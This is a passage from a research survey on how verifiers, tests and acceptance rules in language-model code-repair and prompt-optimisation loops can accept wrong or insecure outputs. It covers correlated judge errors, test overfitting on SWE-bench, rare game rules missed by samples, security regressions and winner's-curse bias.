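Adding a second verifier may seem like a cheap way to avoid false acceptances. If two verifiers each pass 10 percent of wrong programs and their errors are independent, both will pass only 1 percent. In general, though, the chance that both pass a wrong program is

f₁ × f₂ + D

where f₁ and f₂ are their separate false-acceptance rates and D is the extra overlap between their errors.

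Gao and colleagues had three language models score every recorded version and set each model's threshold so that it accepted 70 percent of them. Of the versions each model accepted, 5.0 percent were wrong for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.1 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 24.0 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. About 30 percent of all versions were wrong, so each Qwen verifier passed roughly one wrong program in ten. D for the two Qwen models was 6 points, which means that both passed about 7 percent of wrong programs, compared with the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.64, with a very wide confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.94.

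DeepSeek's errors were almost uncorrelated with those of Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation of 0.02. By the same arithmetic, that pair would pass about 5 percent of wrong programs, slightly fewer than the two Qwen models together. But DeepSeek rejected about a quarter of the correct programs, while each Qwen model rejected roughly one in twenty.

Newer models share errors even when they come from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is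 the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The three strong models count as 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten weaker open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, counts as 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found something similar when nine judges from seven model families assessed whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

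Evidence is mixed on whether choosing another developer's model helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between companies among the strongest models. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, but the majority vote of six strong and five weak judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for three strong models from different companies. These judges compared pieces of text, so the figures may differ for code.

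### Real repositories

A real project has many files, and its existing tests may not cover the fault. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 914 failed runs in which agents had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of them, the agent had earlier written something close to the reference fix and then spoiled it. Five of those earlier versions were identical to the reference apart from spacing, and all five passed the full test suite when the researchers restored them.

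Restoring a saved checkpoint could therefore have fixed those five runs, and perhaps up to 30 whose earlier versions closely matched the reference. But the researchers identified these versions by comparing them with the reference fix, which a working agent does not have. The agent would need tests good enough to identify the right version, and running a full suite after every edit takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues suggest using signals that take less computation to decide when to run it.

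Gao and colleagues tested their guard on 24 past bugs from nine Python projects, using four models with 288 runs each. The models produced only 5, 12, 6 and 4 accepted results, because most runs used up their 15 actions first. With Qwen2.5-14B, the guard prevented all four wrong acceptances but also the only correct one. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had six wrong acceptances with the guard and none without it, because the separate check passed incorrect patches. Two further experiments with Devstral Small 2, of 576 runs each, varied the parts of the guard and the number of repairs allowed. No effect was significant after correction. Too few runs finished to establish whether the guard helps on real projects.

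*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter system, which ties every instruction, patch, report and review to an exact version and rejects anything that does not match. On 20 SWE-bench tasks with 30 minutes for each, it produced a correct fix in 7 of 19 scored runs, compared with 11 of 19 for an agent with a plain independent review and 14 of 20 for an ordinary agent. None of the 19 runs, including the seven with a correct fix, completed the system's own procedure for declaring a task finished. The study is exploratory because the researchers cut it short after seeing interim results.

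## Code refined against tests that miss faults

Only 2.4 percent of the programs that passed Gao and colleagues' visible tests were wrong. Most test suites are weaker, and a loop that repairs a program until it passes a weak suite can still produce a faulty program.

Researchers knew about this problem before language models wrote code. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. In one of those studies, which examined two older repair tools, plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools also found fewer correct repairs when they searched a larger set of possible patches, because they stopped at a wrong patch first.

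### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model writes independent programs for a task until one passes the tests. One percent of its programs are correct and always pass, and 5 percent of the wrong ones also pass. The chance that a program passes is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0595. The chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0595)^20, or about 71 percent. But only 0.01/0.0595, or about 17 percent, of the accepted programs are correct. Allowing 100 attempts makes the loop almost certain to accept a program, but the share of accepted programs that are correct is still about 17 percent.

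Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), showed that real models have this ceiling. They used the original tests of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger test suites for the same tasks as the held-out check. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the larger suites more often than those by stronger models. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

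One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded each number down to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests missed this fault because they contained only integers.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes extra attempts riskier. As with repeated repairs, the easy tasks drop out first, and the loop spends its later attempts on hard ones, where most programs that pass are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and 87 percent of attempts at them are correct. The rest are hard, and only 13 percent of attempts are correct. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results, as shares of all tasks:

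| Attempt on which a program passes | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All later attempts | 4.4% | 7.3% |

From the third attempt on, the loop accepts more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. If it does twice as much harm, the loop should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, it's better not to use the model.

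The real runs followed a similar pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models. False acceptances rose much more slowly for those models, and the researchers could not explain why. They excluded tasks where the original tests rejected a program that passed the larger suite, so their results cover false acceptances but not false rejections.

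This arithmetic may not hold when feedback guides the repairs, because a failure report can make the next candidate more likely to be correct, or more likely to pass the tests while still being wrong.

### Repairing real bugs against generated tests

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured the result of such repairs on 449 issues from real Python projects. A bug report rarely comes with a test that reproduces the bug, so one system wrote a test from the report and another wrote a patch. The held-out tests were those the project's developers had added with their own fix.

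The generated test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it does, the loop stops. Otherwise, a language model decides whether the patch or the test is at fault and rewrites that part, for up to 15 rounds. A regression guard keeps the current pair of patch and test unless the new pair earns a higher reward, which is the average of three numbers:

- 1 if the test fails on the old code, otherwise 0
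- 1 if the test passes on the patched code, otherwise 0
- the share of added and deleted lines that the test runs

This guard is a poor measure of progress. While the test fails on both the old and the patched code, the first two numbers stay at 1 and 0, so a new patch can replace the current one only if the test runs a larger share of its changed lines. That is weak evidence that the new patch is closer to a fix.

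With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first patch passed the generated test on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches failed the developers' tests. The researchers call this share the overfitting rate, and here it was 21.8 percent. The loop then ran on the other 220 tasks and produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests. Of these, 14 failed the developers' tests, which raised the overall overfitting rate to 25.5 percent. GPT-4o's rate rose from 33.0 to 35.9 percent.

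The other eight patches were correct, but the net gain was only five tasks. One of the eight tasks already had a correct patch, and the loop broke correct patches on two other tasks. All three tasks had entered the loop because the generated test wrongly rejected their original patches.

The high failure rate among the 22 patches may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to feedback making the patches worse. The loop worked only on tasks where the first patch had failed the generated test, and these were probably harder than average. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare the repairs with fresh attempts at the same 220 tasks.

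#### A patch that fits one example

One issue concerned the web framework Django. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON with single quotes, as Python does, so `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared as `{'foo': 'bar'}`. The generated test checked exactly this example, and the first patch failed it.

The repaired patch converted the value to JSON text and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder that Django uses for empty fields. It passed the generated test. The developers' test also included a value that cannot be written as JSON, because one of its keys is a pair of strings, and required the page to display that value in Python's notation. The patch would make this field look empty to an administrator even though it contained data.

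#### Hiding the tests, or revealing the real ones

Hiding the test might keep the generator from fitting its patches to it, so the researchers tried telling Claude only whether each patch had passed. The number of passing patches fell from 22 to 18, and the number of correct ones from 8 to 5. When the researchers also withheld other hints, such as the line likely to contain the bug, 14 patches passed and 6 were correct. More than half of the passing patches were still wrong in both trials, though the counts are too small to rank the three versions.

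They also ran the loop with the developers' own tests. Of the 223 patches that passed with Claude, 13 (5.8 percent) broke something that had worked before, as did 22 of 194 with GPT-4o. Even the right tests for a bug do not cover the rest of the project. The benefit of having the right tests is unclear, because the text describes a rise from 229 to 243 resolved tasks while the results table shows only 210.

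Test coverage might help flag overfitted patches, but it would miss many because coverage was only slightly lower for them. On average, the generated tests ran 90 percent of the changed lines in overfitted patches and 95 percent in correct ones.

### Tests that the repairing agent cannot change

When the same agent writes a patch and its test, one oversight can affect both. If a bug appears only when a list is empty and the agent overlooks that case, the patch may leave the bug in place and the test may still pass because it uses only non-empty lists. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides this work between two agents.

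The test agent sees the bug report and the faulty code, but never the patch. It has five attempts to write a test, and the system accepts a test only if it fails on the faulty code. Neither agent can change an accepted test. The repair agent writes a patch and sees the test's output but not its source. It can revise the patch up to five times, and the loop stops as soon as the test passes. If there is no accepted test, the system keeps the first patch.

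The loop does not retain the best patch found so far, so if the fifth revision still fails, the system submits that revision even if an earlier patch was better. The repair agent can avoid this by submitting a patch that fails the test when it believes the test is wrong.

In one Django task, the first patch was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type but skipped the check when the argument was an empty list. The independent test covered that case, and the repair agent used the failure to correct the condition.

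#### Good tests help and bad tests hurt

The researchers used Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, for both agents. The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the repair agent solved with tests from different sources, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
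| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The benchmark's tests were a held-out check in every row except the last, where the loop also used them for feedback.

Although the untrained Qwen's tests were independent and stayed fixed, they lowered the original repair agent's score by 3.9 points, or about 20 tasks. Only 22.2 percent of these tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 87.8 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's. A test that requires the wrong behaviour makes the repair agent revise correct patches. Returning the first patch whenever the loop ended without a pass might have preserved some of those patches, but the researchers did not try this.

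They trained the test agent instead. Training it to imitate 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised the share of valid tests to 39.6 percent, and doubling the examples brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 62.2 percent, with a test earning the full reward only if it also passed every correct patch and failed every incorrect one in a collection of patches for the same bug.

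The two trained agents together solved 72.6 percent, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent without tests. Training the repair agent to write better first patches accounts for 7.1 of those points, and feedback from the tests accounts for the other 4.3. The comparison did not control for compute, and the full system also had to generate the tests and revisions.

Three ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system, show what the repair agent's training contributed:

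| Training of the repair agent | First patch | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| No practice with test feedback | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| No extra reward for a correct first patch | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Practice with generated tests instead of the benchmark's kind | 67.6% | 70.9% |

Practice with feedback thus raised the final result by 2.3 points but did not improve the first patches. The repair agent could not edit the test in any of these comparisons, so they do not measure the benefit of keeping the test fixed.

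Tests also helped a stronger agent. With GPT-5.6-sol in both roles, generated tests raised success from 81.5 to 85.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4 percent. The fix for a typical bug in Pro must make three official tests pass, compared with one in Verified, so a generated test focused on one behaviour probably leaves more unchecked.

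Stricter tests can also reject valid solutions. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' version. Some changed a different part of the code. A test written around one particular fix could reject such patches.

### A rule that the sample never shows

A faulty program can pass every test when the case that would expose its fault is rare. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a companion study to *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write programs that calculate the result of each move in a board game. The loop checked each program against recorded games in which both players moved at random. It allowed up to five rounds of repair and accepted the program once it matched every recorded move. A planner, which chooses moves by looking ahead, then played the game using the accepted program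 as its rulebook.

The main test used a small chess-like game with an added rule that if nobody has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The written rules given to the model left this out. The rule decided only 2.5 percent of random games, but about half of the games between competent players, who reached the limit more often.

If a rule decides a share r of random games, the probability that N games all miss it is

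(1 − r)^N

With r = 0.0253 and the 40 games used for refinement, that is 36 percent. Getting it below 1 percent would take 180 games.

The loop accepted nine of 20 programs, and none of their samples contained a game decided by the missing rule. Ten of the other samples did contain one, and none of those ten programs ever matched all the moves, so the check caught the fault when the sample included such a game. But the model did not work out the missing rule in any of the ten, even with the mismatches as feedback.

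The nine accepted programs matched every sampled move. With draws counted as half a win, a planner using them scored 34.5 percent against the same planner using the true rules, compared with 49.9 percent when both sides used the true rules. When the written rules included the tie-break, the loop accepted all 20 programs and the planner scored 47.1 percent. In this experiment, completing the specification worked much better than giving the model more examples.

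Average accuracy would not have revealed the fault. A hand-written program without the tie-break, which played much like the generated ones, agreed with the true game on at least 98 percent of the positions a planner visited, yet lost 1.6 games for every one it won.

Using a different kind of test case can help more than adding many of the same kind. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games and then lost every match. When he replaced one of those random games with a game played by a competent planner, the program failed four checks. The planner needs a correct version of the rules, which a user building a new program may not have.

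The same fault appeared in a simulation of a cart on a track with a wall that random driving rarely reached. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, every sample without a collision led to an accepted program that left out the wall, and the planner then drove the cart into the wall in every run. Here the models could learn from a collision when the sample contained one. In those cases, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts across this task and a similar one with a pendulum.

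Using a separate sample for the final check reduces the risk. If the loop refines a program on N random runs and then checks it on M fresh ones, the probability that all the runs miss the rule is (1 − r)^(N + M). For the board game, 40 fresh games would reduce this probability from 36 to 13 percent.

### Security lost over ten rounds

Like the competent players in the board game, attackers look for the rare inputs on which a program fails. Functional tests mostly use ordinary inputs, so a loop can remove a program's defences while the program still passes every test.

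In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise 24 small Python and Java programs ten times in a row. The programs handled security-sensitive work such as database queries and logins. Each program had four such runs, one asking for new features, one for more speed, one for better security, and one for improvements in vague terms, which made 96 runs in total.

The researchers counted warnings from Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known patterns of vulnerability without running it. After ten rounds, 43.7 percent of the runs had more warnings than the original program. The share was 52.8 percent for requests to add features and 28.6 percent even for requests to improve security. The shares for the four types of request average 41.0 percent, but with equal groups they should average 43.7 percent, so the breakdown is only approximate.

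These counts include minor warnings. When the researchers counted only serious warnings, 4.2 to 10.5 percent of runs got worse, depending on which of three other models they used.

A scanner can also miss the removal of a defence. In one case, when asked to simplify the code, the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database queries still used a safe format, so the scanner found nothing new. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after the ten rounds to look for such losses. The loop never used these reviews, so they served as a held-out check, although a language model can be wrong about security too.

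#### Four gates and a rollback

Chen and colleagues then built a regression guard that checks several properties at once. A revision must pass four gates:

- It passes all the functional tests.
- The scanner finds no increase in serious warnings, and the density of warnings hardly rises.
- The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within fixed limits.
- The code's important defences, which the system calls anchors, are still present.

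The system finds anchors before each revision. It looks for functions with names such as "validate" or "authenticate", and for common defensive code such as permission checks. It also traces how user input reaches dangerous operations, such as running a database command, and marks the functions that check the input on the way. In the example above, the last gate would reject the revision because the validation function is missing.

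When a revision fails, the generator receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of retries, the system rolls back to the last accepted version and moves on to the next request. The system also turns repeated failures into written advice for later rounds, such as using a safe query format instead of building queries by joining text.

The researchers compared this system with simpler protections using GPT-5-Nano:

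| Protection | Runs with more serious scanner warnings | Runs with more security flaws found by the reviewer | Total lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Functional tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zeros in the first column of results are expected, because those methods reject any revision that adds serious warnings. The reviewer's findings are more informative, because they show that hidden flaws increased in a fifth of the runs that used the scanner as a safeguard.

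The researchers suggest that passing a scan encourages the model to attempt larger changes, but the runs with a scanner changed slightly fewer lines than those without protection. The increase from 12.5 to 20.8 percent could also be due to chance, since it is a difference of eight runs if each method had 96, as in the rest of the study.

The drop to 2.1 percent (two runs) is stronger evidence. The full system changed far more lines than the combination of tests and scanner, so the drop does not seem to come simply from making fewer changes. The anchors are a likely reason, but the full system also limited the size of revisions and gave written advice. We cannot tell from the ablations whether the anchors caused the drop, because they counted only scanner warnings.

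With the extra protection, the full system completed only 77 percent of the requested changes and rolled back the rest, while the unprotected loop accepted every change. Without the written advice, the protected system completed only 66 percent. The generator fixed 53 percent of rejected revisions with the advice and 23 percent without it.

#### Flaws that pass the tests and the reviewer

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for security flaws in code that had passed its functional checks. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. A scanner and a scoring rule based on risky code patterns flagged 252 programs that had passed. The researchers examined these by hand and confirmed security failures in 170, or about one in six of all results.

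In 48 percent of the failures, the agent left out a defence that the task needed. In 31 percent, it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21 percent it added a defence that an attacker could bypass. In one task, a program built a system command from user input, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the program passed.

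Some of the systems include a separate agent that reviews the code. In one task, the program had to read files that the user named. The planning agent did not restrict it to a safe folder, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking only that it worked. In systems with several agents, the three most common failure patterns cover 87 of the 170 failures, and all three include a reviewer that approved the flawed code.

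These cases do not show how often reviewers fail, because the study would not have counted a flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed. The overall rate of one in six is also uncertain. It was measured on an older, small model and on tasks that the researchers chose partly to find more kinds of failure. They examined only programs that the automatic checks had flagged, so a program whose flaw escaped both the scanner and the scoring rule would count as a success.

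## Instructions kept because they scored better on a small sample

In some loops, a model rewrites its own instructions, the text that tells it how to do a task. The loop tests each rewrite on a sample of questions with known answers and keeps it if the model gets more of them right than it does with the current instructions. If the sample is small, a rewrite that is no better can score higher by chance, even when the verifier marks every answer correctly.

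Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far such scores exceed true accuracy. Their loop starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model sees the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores all four versions on the same questions, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. They also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions.

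### Why the best score is too high

Suppose that all four rewrites would answer 60 percent of questions correctly in the long run. On a sample of 16 questions, each score will typically be off by about 12 points. The loop picks the rewrite with the highest score, which will usually have been lucky, so the winning score will average about 73 percent. With 256 questions, it would average about 63 percent. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

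Real rewrites differ in quality, so the winner is usually partly better and partly lucky. Hu and Tang's formula separates the two. On average, the measured gain of the best rewrite exceeds its true gain by

(1 − h) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the standard deviation of the chance errors that differ between rewrites, then σ = √(s² + e²) and h = s²/σ². The factor κ is how many standard deviations the highest of several random draws lies above the average. It is 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for 16. The formula assumes that the effects and errors are normally distributed and that the loop has not used the questions before.

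With s = 6 points and e = 8 points, σ is 10 and h is 0.36, so the overstatement is 0.64 × 10 × 1.03, or 6.6 points. With 16 times as many questions, e falls to 2 and the overstatement to 0.7 points. Trying 16 rewrites instead of four on the small sample raises the overstatement from 6.6 to 11.3 points, because there are more chances for one to score well by luck.

This overstatement can make a worse instruction look like an improvement. If these rewrites are on average 5 points worse than the incumbent, the best of four will score 10.3 points above their average and so appear 5.3 points better than the incumbent. But only 36 percent of the 10.3 points, or 3.7 points, is real, so the winner is actually 1.3 points worse than the incumbent.

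Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Greedy acceptance adds a further bias because it discards every rewrite that scored badly by chance. If a rewrite is truly 8 points worse and the chance error is 8 points, it will pass only 16 percent of the time, but when it passes, it will appear about 4 points better on average.

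The researchers checked the formula by splitting the held-out questions, choosing winners on one part and measuring them on the other. With 16 questions, only 1 to 51 percent of a winner's apparent advantage over the average rewrite was real. The formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points across nine combinations of model, task and software, and samples of 8 to 256 questions.

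### When the loop reuses its questions

Most systems score every rewrite on the same questions, which saves money but leaves any luck in the incumbent's score uncorrected. An incumbent with a true accuracy of 60 percent might get 12 of the 16 questions right, or 75 percent. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65 percent will usually score lower than that, and the loop will then reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The margin in a regression guard also makes rewrites harder to accept, but its size is chosen deliberately, whereas the size of this effect depends on chance.

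An incumbent may score well because its wording happens to suit these 16 questions. A rewrite that keeps most of that wording also keeps the advantage, and the effect disappears. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger.

In the runs with 16 questions, scores overstated the gain from first-round replacements by 9.1 points on average, compared with a predicted 9.0, although the prediction was off by up to 6 points on single tasks. Later replacements had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same questions. Scores overstated their gain by 5.2 points, while the formula for fresh questions gives 9.7. This fits the lock-in explanation, though the researchers did not isolate the cause. The smaller errors still accumulated, and the incumbent's excess score averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after the tenth.

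Drawing new questions in every round would keep a lucky score from carrying over to later rounds, but it may not improve the result. In a small trial with 64 questions and three runs of each kind, the loop with new questions replaced its current instructions twice as often as the loop that reused its questions, and ended with a smaller real gain (14.4 points against 21.3). When most rewrites are harmful, each new sample gives a harmful one another chance to outscore the current instructions by luck.

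### The preregistered study

Three runs per setting are too few to support firm conclusions, so Hu and Tang fixed the design and five hypotheses of a larger study in a dated plan before starting it. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TREC was the fourth setting. Each version of the loop ran eight times per setting with different random seeds, for 20 rounds per run. The wrong answers shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger scoring sample changed only the accuracy of the scores.

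The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the loop's own questions minus its held-out accuracy.

| Setting | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
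| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The hypothesis that more questions would shrink the excess had the strongest support. The excess fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, and the drop was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

A second hypothesis was that more questions would also increase the real gain. This held for both models on TREC but not on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. There were probably few good rewrites to find on GSM8K, even with better measurement.

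The other three hypotheses failed. An earlier trial had suggested that a loop with 16 questions would make the model worse on Banking77, but in the new runs the model lost only 0.6 points, and only four of the eight runs showed any loss. The score on the loop's 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, so a user who watched only that score would have wrongly concluded that the model was steadily improving.

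The last two hypotheses were about stricter acceptance rules. One rule used a pilot run to estimate how harmful rewrites tend to be, and kept a rewrite only if its expected true gain was positive. It ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and 5.7 points below on GSM8K. The other rule chose the best rewrite on half of the questions, required it to score best again on the other half, and ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average. Neither rule showed the improvement the researchers were looking for, though the average differences were not statistically significant.

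An ordinary significance test did worse than greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, it accepted only one rewrite across all eight runs of the 7B model on TREC, so seven runs ended with their original instruction. The average gain was 1.8 points, compared with 14.0 for greedy acceptance.

Strict rules did help with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, a greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the rule based on a pilot run raised it by 0.28, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8 percent of cases instead of 44. Over a whole run, this caution can do more harm than good if it blocks the large early improvements. Greedy acceptance may also have been more cautious already over a run, because a rewrite had to beat an incumbent whose score was inflated by earlier luck.

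### Accepting changes by a sequential test

ZayxShawn (2026) viewed strict acceptance more favourably in *PACE*. PACE compares a rewrite with the current version one question at a time and ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each remaining question, bets half the stake that the rewrite will win. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the rewrite once the stake reaches 20.

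Eight straight wins raise a stake of 1 above 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but with one loss the rewrite needs ten wins. If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the loop checks the result, so the loop can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. The vote-margin guard described earlier also requires a clear win, but it fixes the number of votes in advance.

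The 5 percent limit applies to each rewrite, not to the whole run, so a loop that tests 20 useless rewrites could accept one on average. The limit also assumes that the questions test each rewrite fairly. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several rewrites before the test, or reusing the questions from round to round, breaks this assumption. Sengupta (2026) makes a more general point in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, that an agent that modifies itself also produces the data and the evaluator on which most statistical guarantees depend.

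ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reusing the same 40 questions to decide which changes to accept and checking the results on 120 fresh ones. In one test, the starting instruction included a harmful sentence, so removing it improved scores substantially. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them did not improve scores on the fresh questions. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful sentence. In another test, there was nothing to gain and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE kept fewer than one change per run and lost almost nothing.

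A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about equally well in both. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted gain to 18 points, PACE secured 14 of them and greedy acceptance secured all 18.

The two studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. PACE's tests offered either one very large improvement or none, which suits a cautious rule, while TREC offered several moderate ones. Hu and Tang also tried PACE's test on single decisions. With 16 questions it gained 0.02 points per decision, so it avoided greedy acceptance's losses mostly by accepting nothing. With 128 questions it gained 0.43 points, slightly less than greedy acceptance at 0.50. For whole runs, they used a related betting test instead of PACE. In three TREC runs with 16 questions, it accepted nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, the betting test gained 16.0 points and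 greedy acceptance gained 17.8.

PACE therefore makes most sense when needless changes are harmful, or when good changes are rare and bring large gains. ZayxShawn likewise advises against using it when the expected gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless change.

### Newer models and prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang repeated the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction produced by an earlier run, because the small Qwen2.5 models were by then two years old and a one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. They also measured two published prompt optimisers, programs that search for better instructions. GEPA has a model study its failures and write improved instructions, then returns the one with the best score on a fixed set of validation questions. MIPROv2 writes a list of instructions at the start and searches among them.

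The table compares the gain on the questions used for selection with the gain on the 600 held-out questions, again in points.

| System and task | Reported, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Reported, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
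| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The researchers averaged eight runs for the loop, including four they added after seeing the first results, and five for the optimisers. The overstatement in validation scores affects users who treat those scores as a measure of progress, but not GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

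GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the number of questions. Both versions could score 2,250 answers in total, so GEPA collected 91 instructions with 16 questions but only nine with 256, and the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. But choosing from 91 instructions also leaves more room for luck. The overstatement on TREC was 26.5 points, nearly twice the 14.1 that the formula predicts, probably because each instruction had been partly selected on the same questions before the final choice.

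MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions in both versions, so using more questions improved only its choice. On TREC, this doubled the real gain but required 16 times as much scoring. Ties were also common with 16 questions. In three of the ten runs, six to nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the one it had started with.

### Measuring the gain on fresh questions

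Since stricter acceptance did not solve the problem, Hu and Tang recommend leaving the loop unchanged and, once it has finished, scoring the first and final instructions on new questions. The difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the gain.

In a test of 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the true gain averaged 6.2 points. The gain the loop reported was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. Scoring both instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. This takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop uses to score its rewrites.

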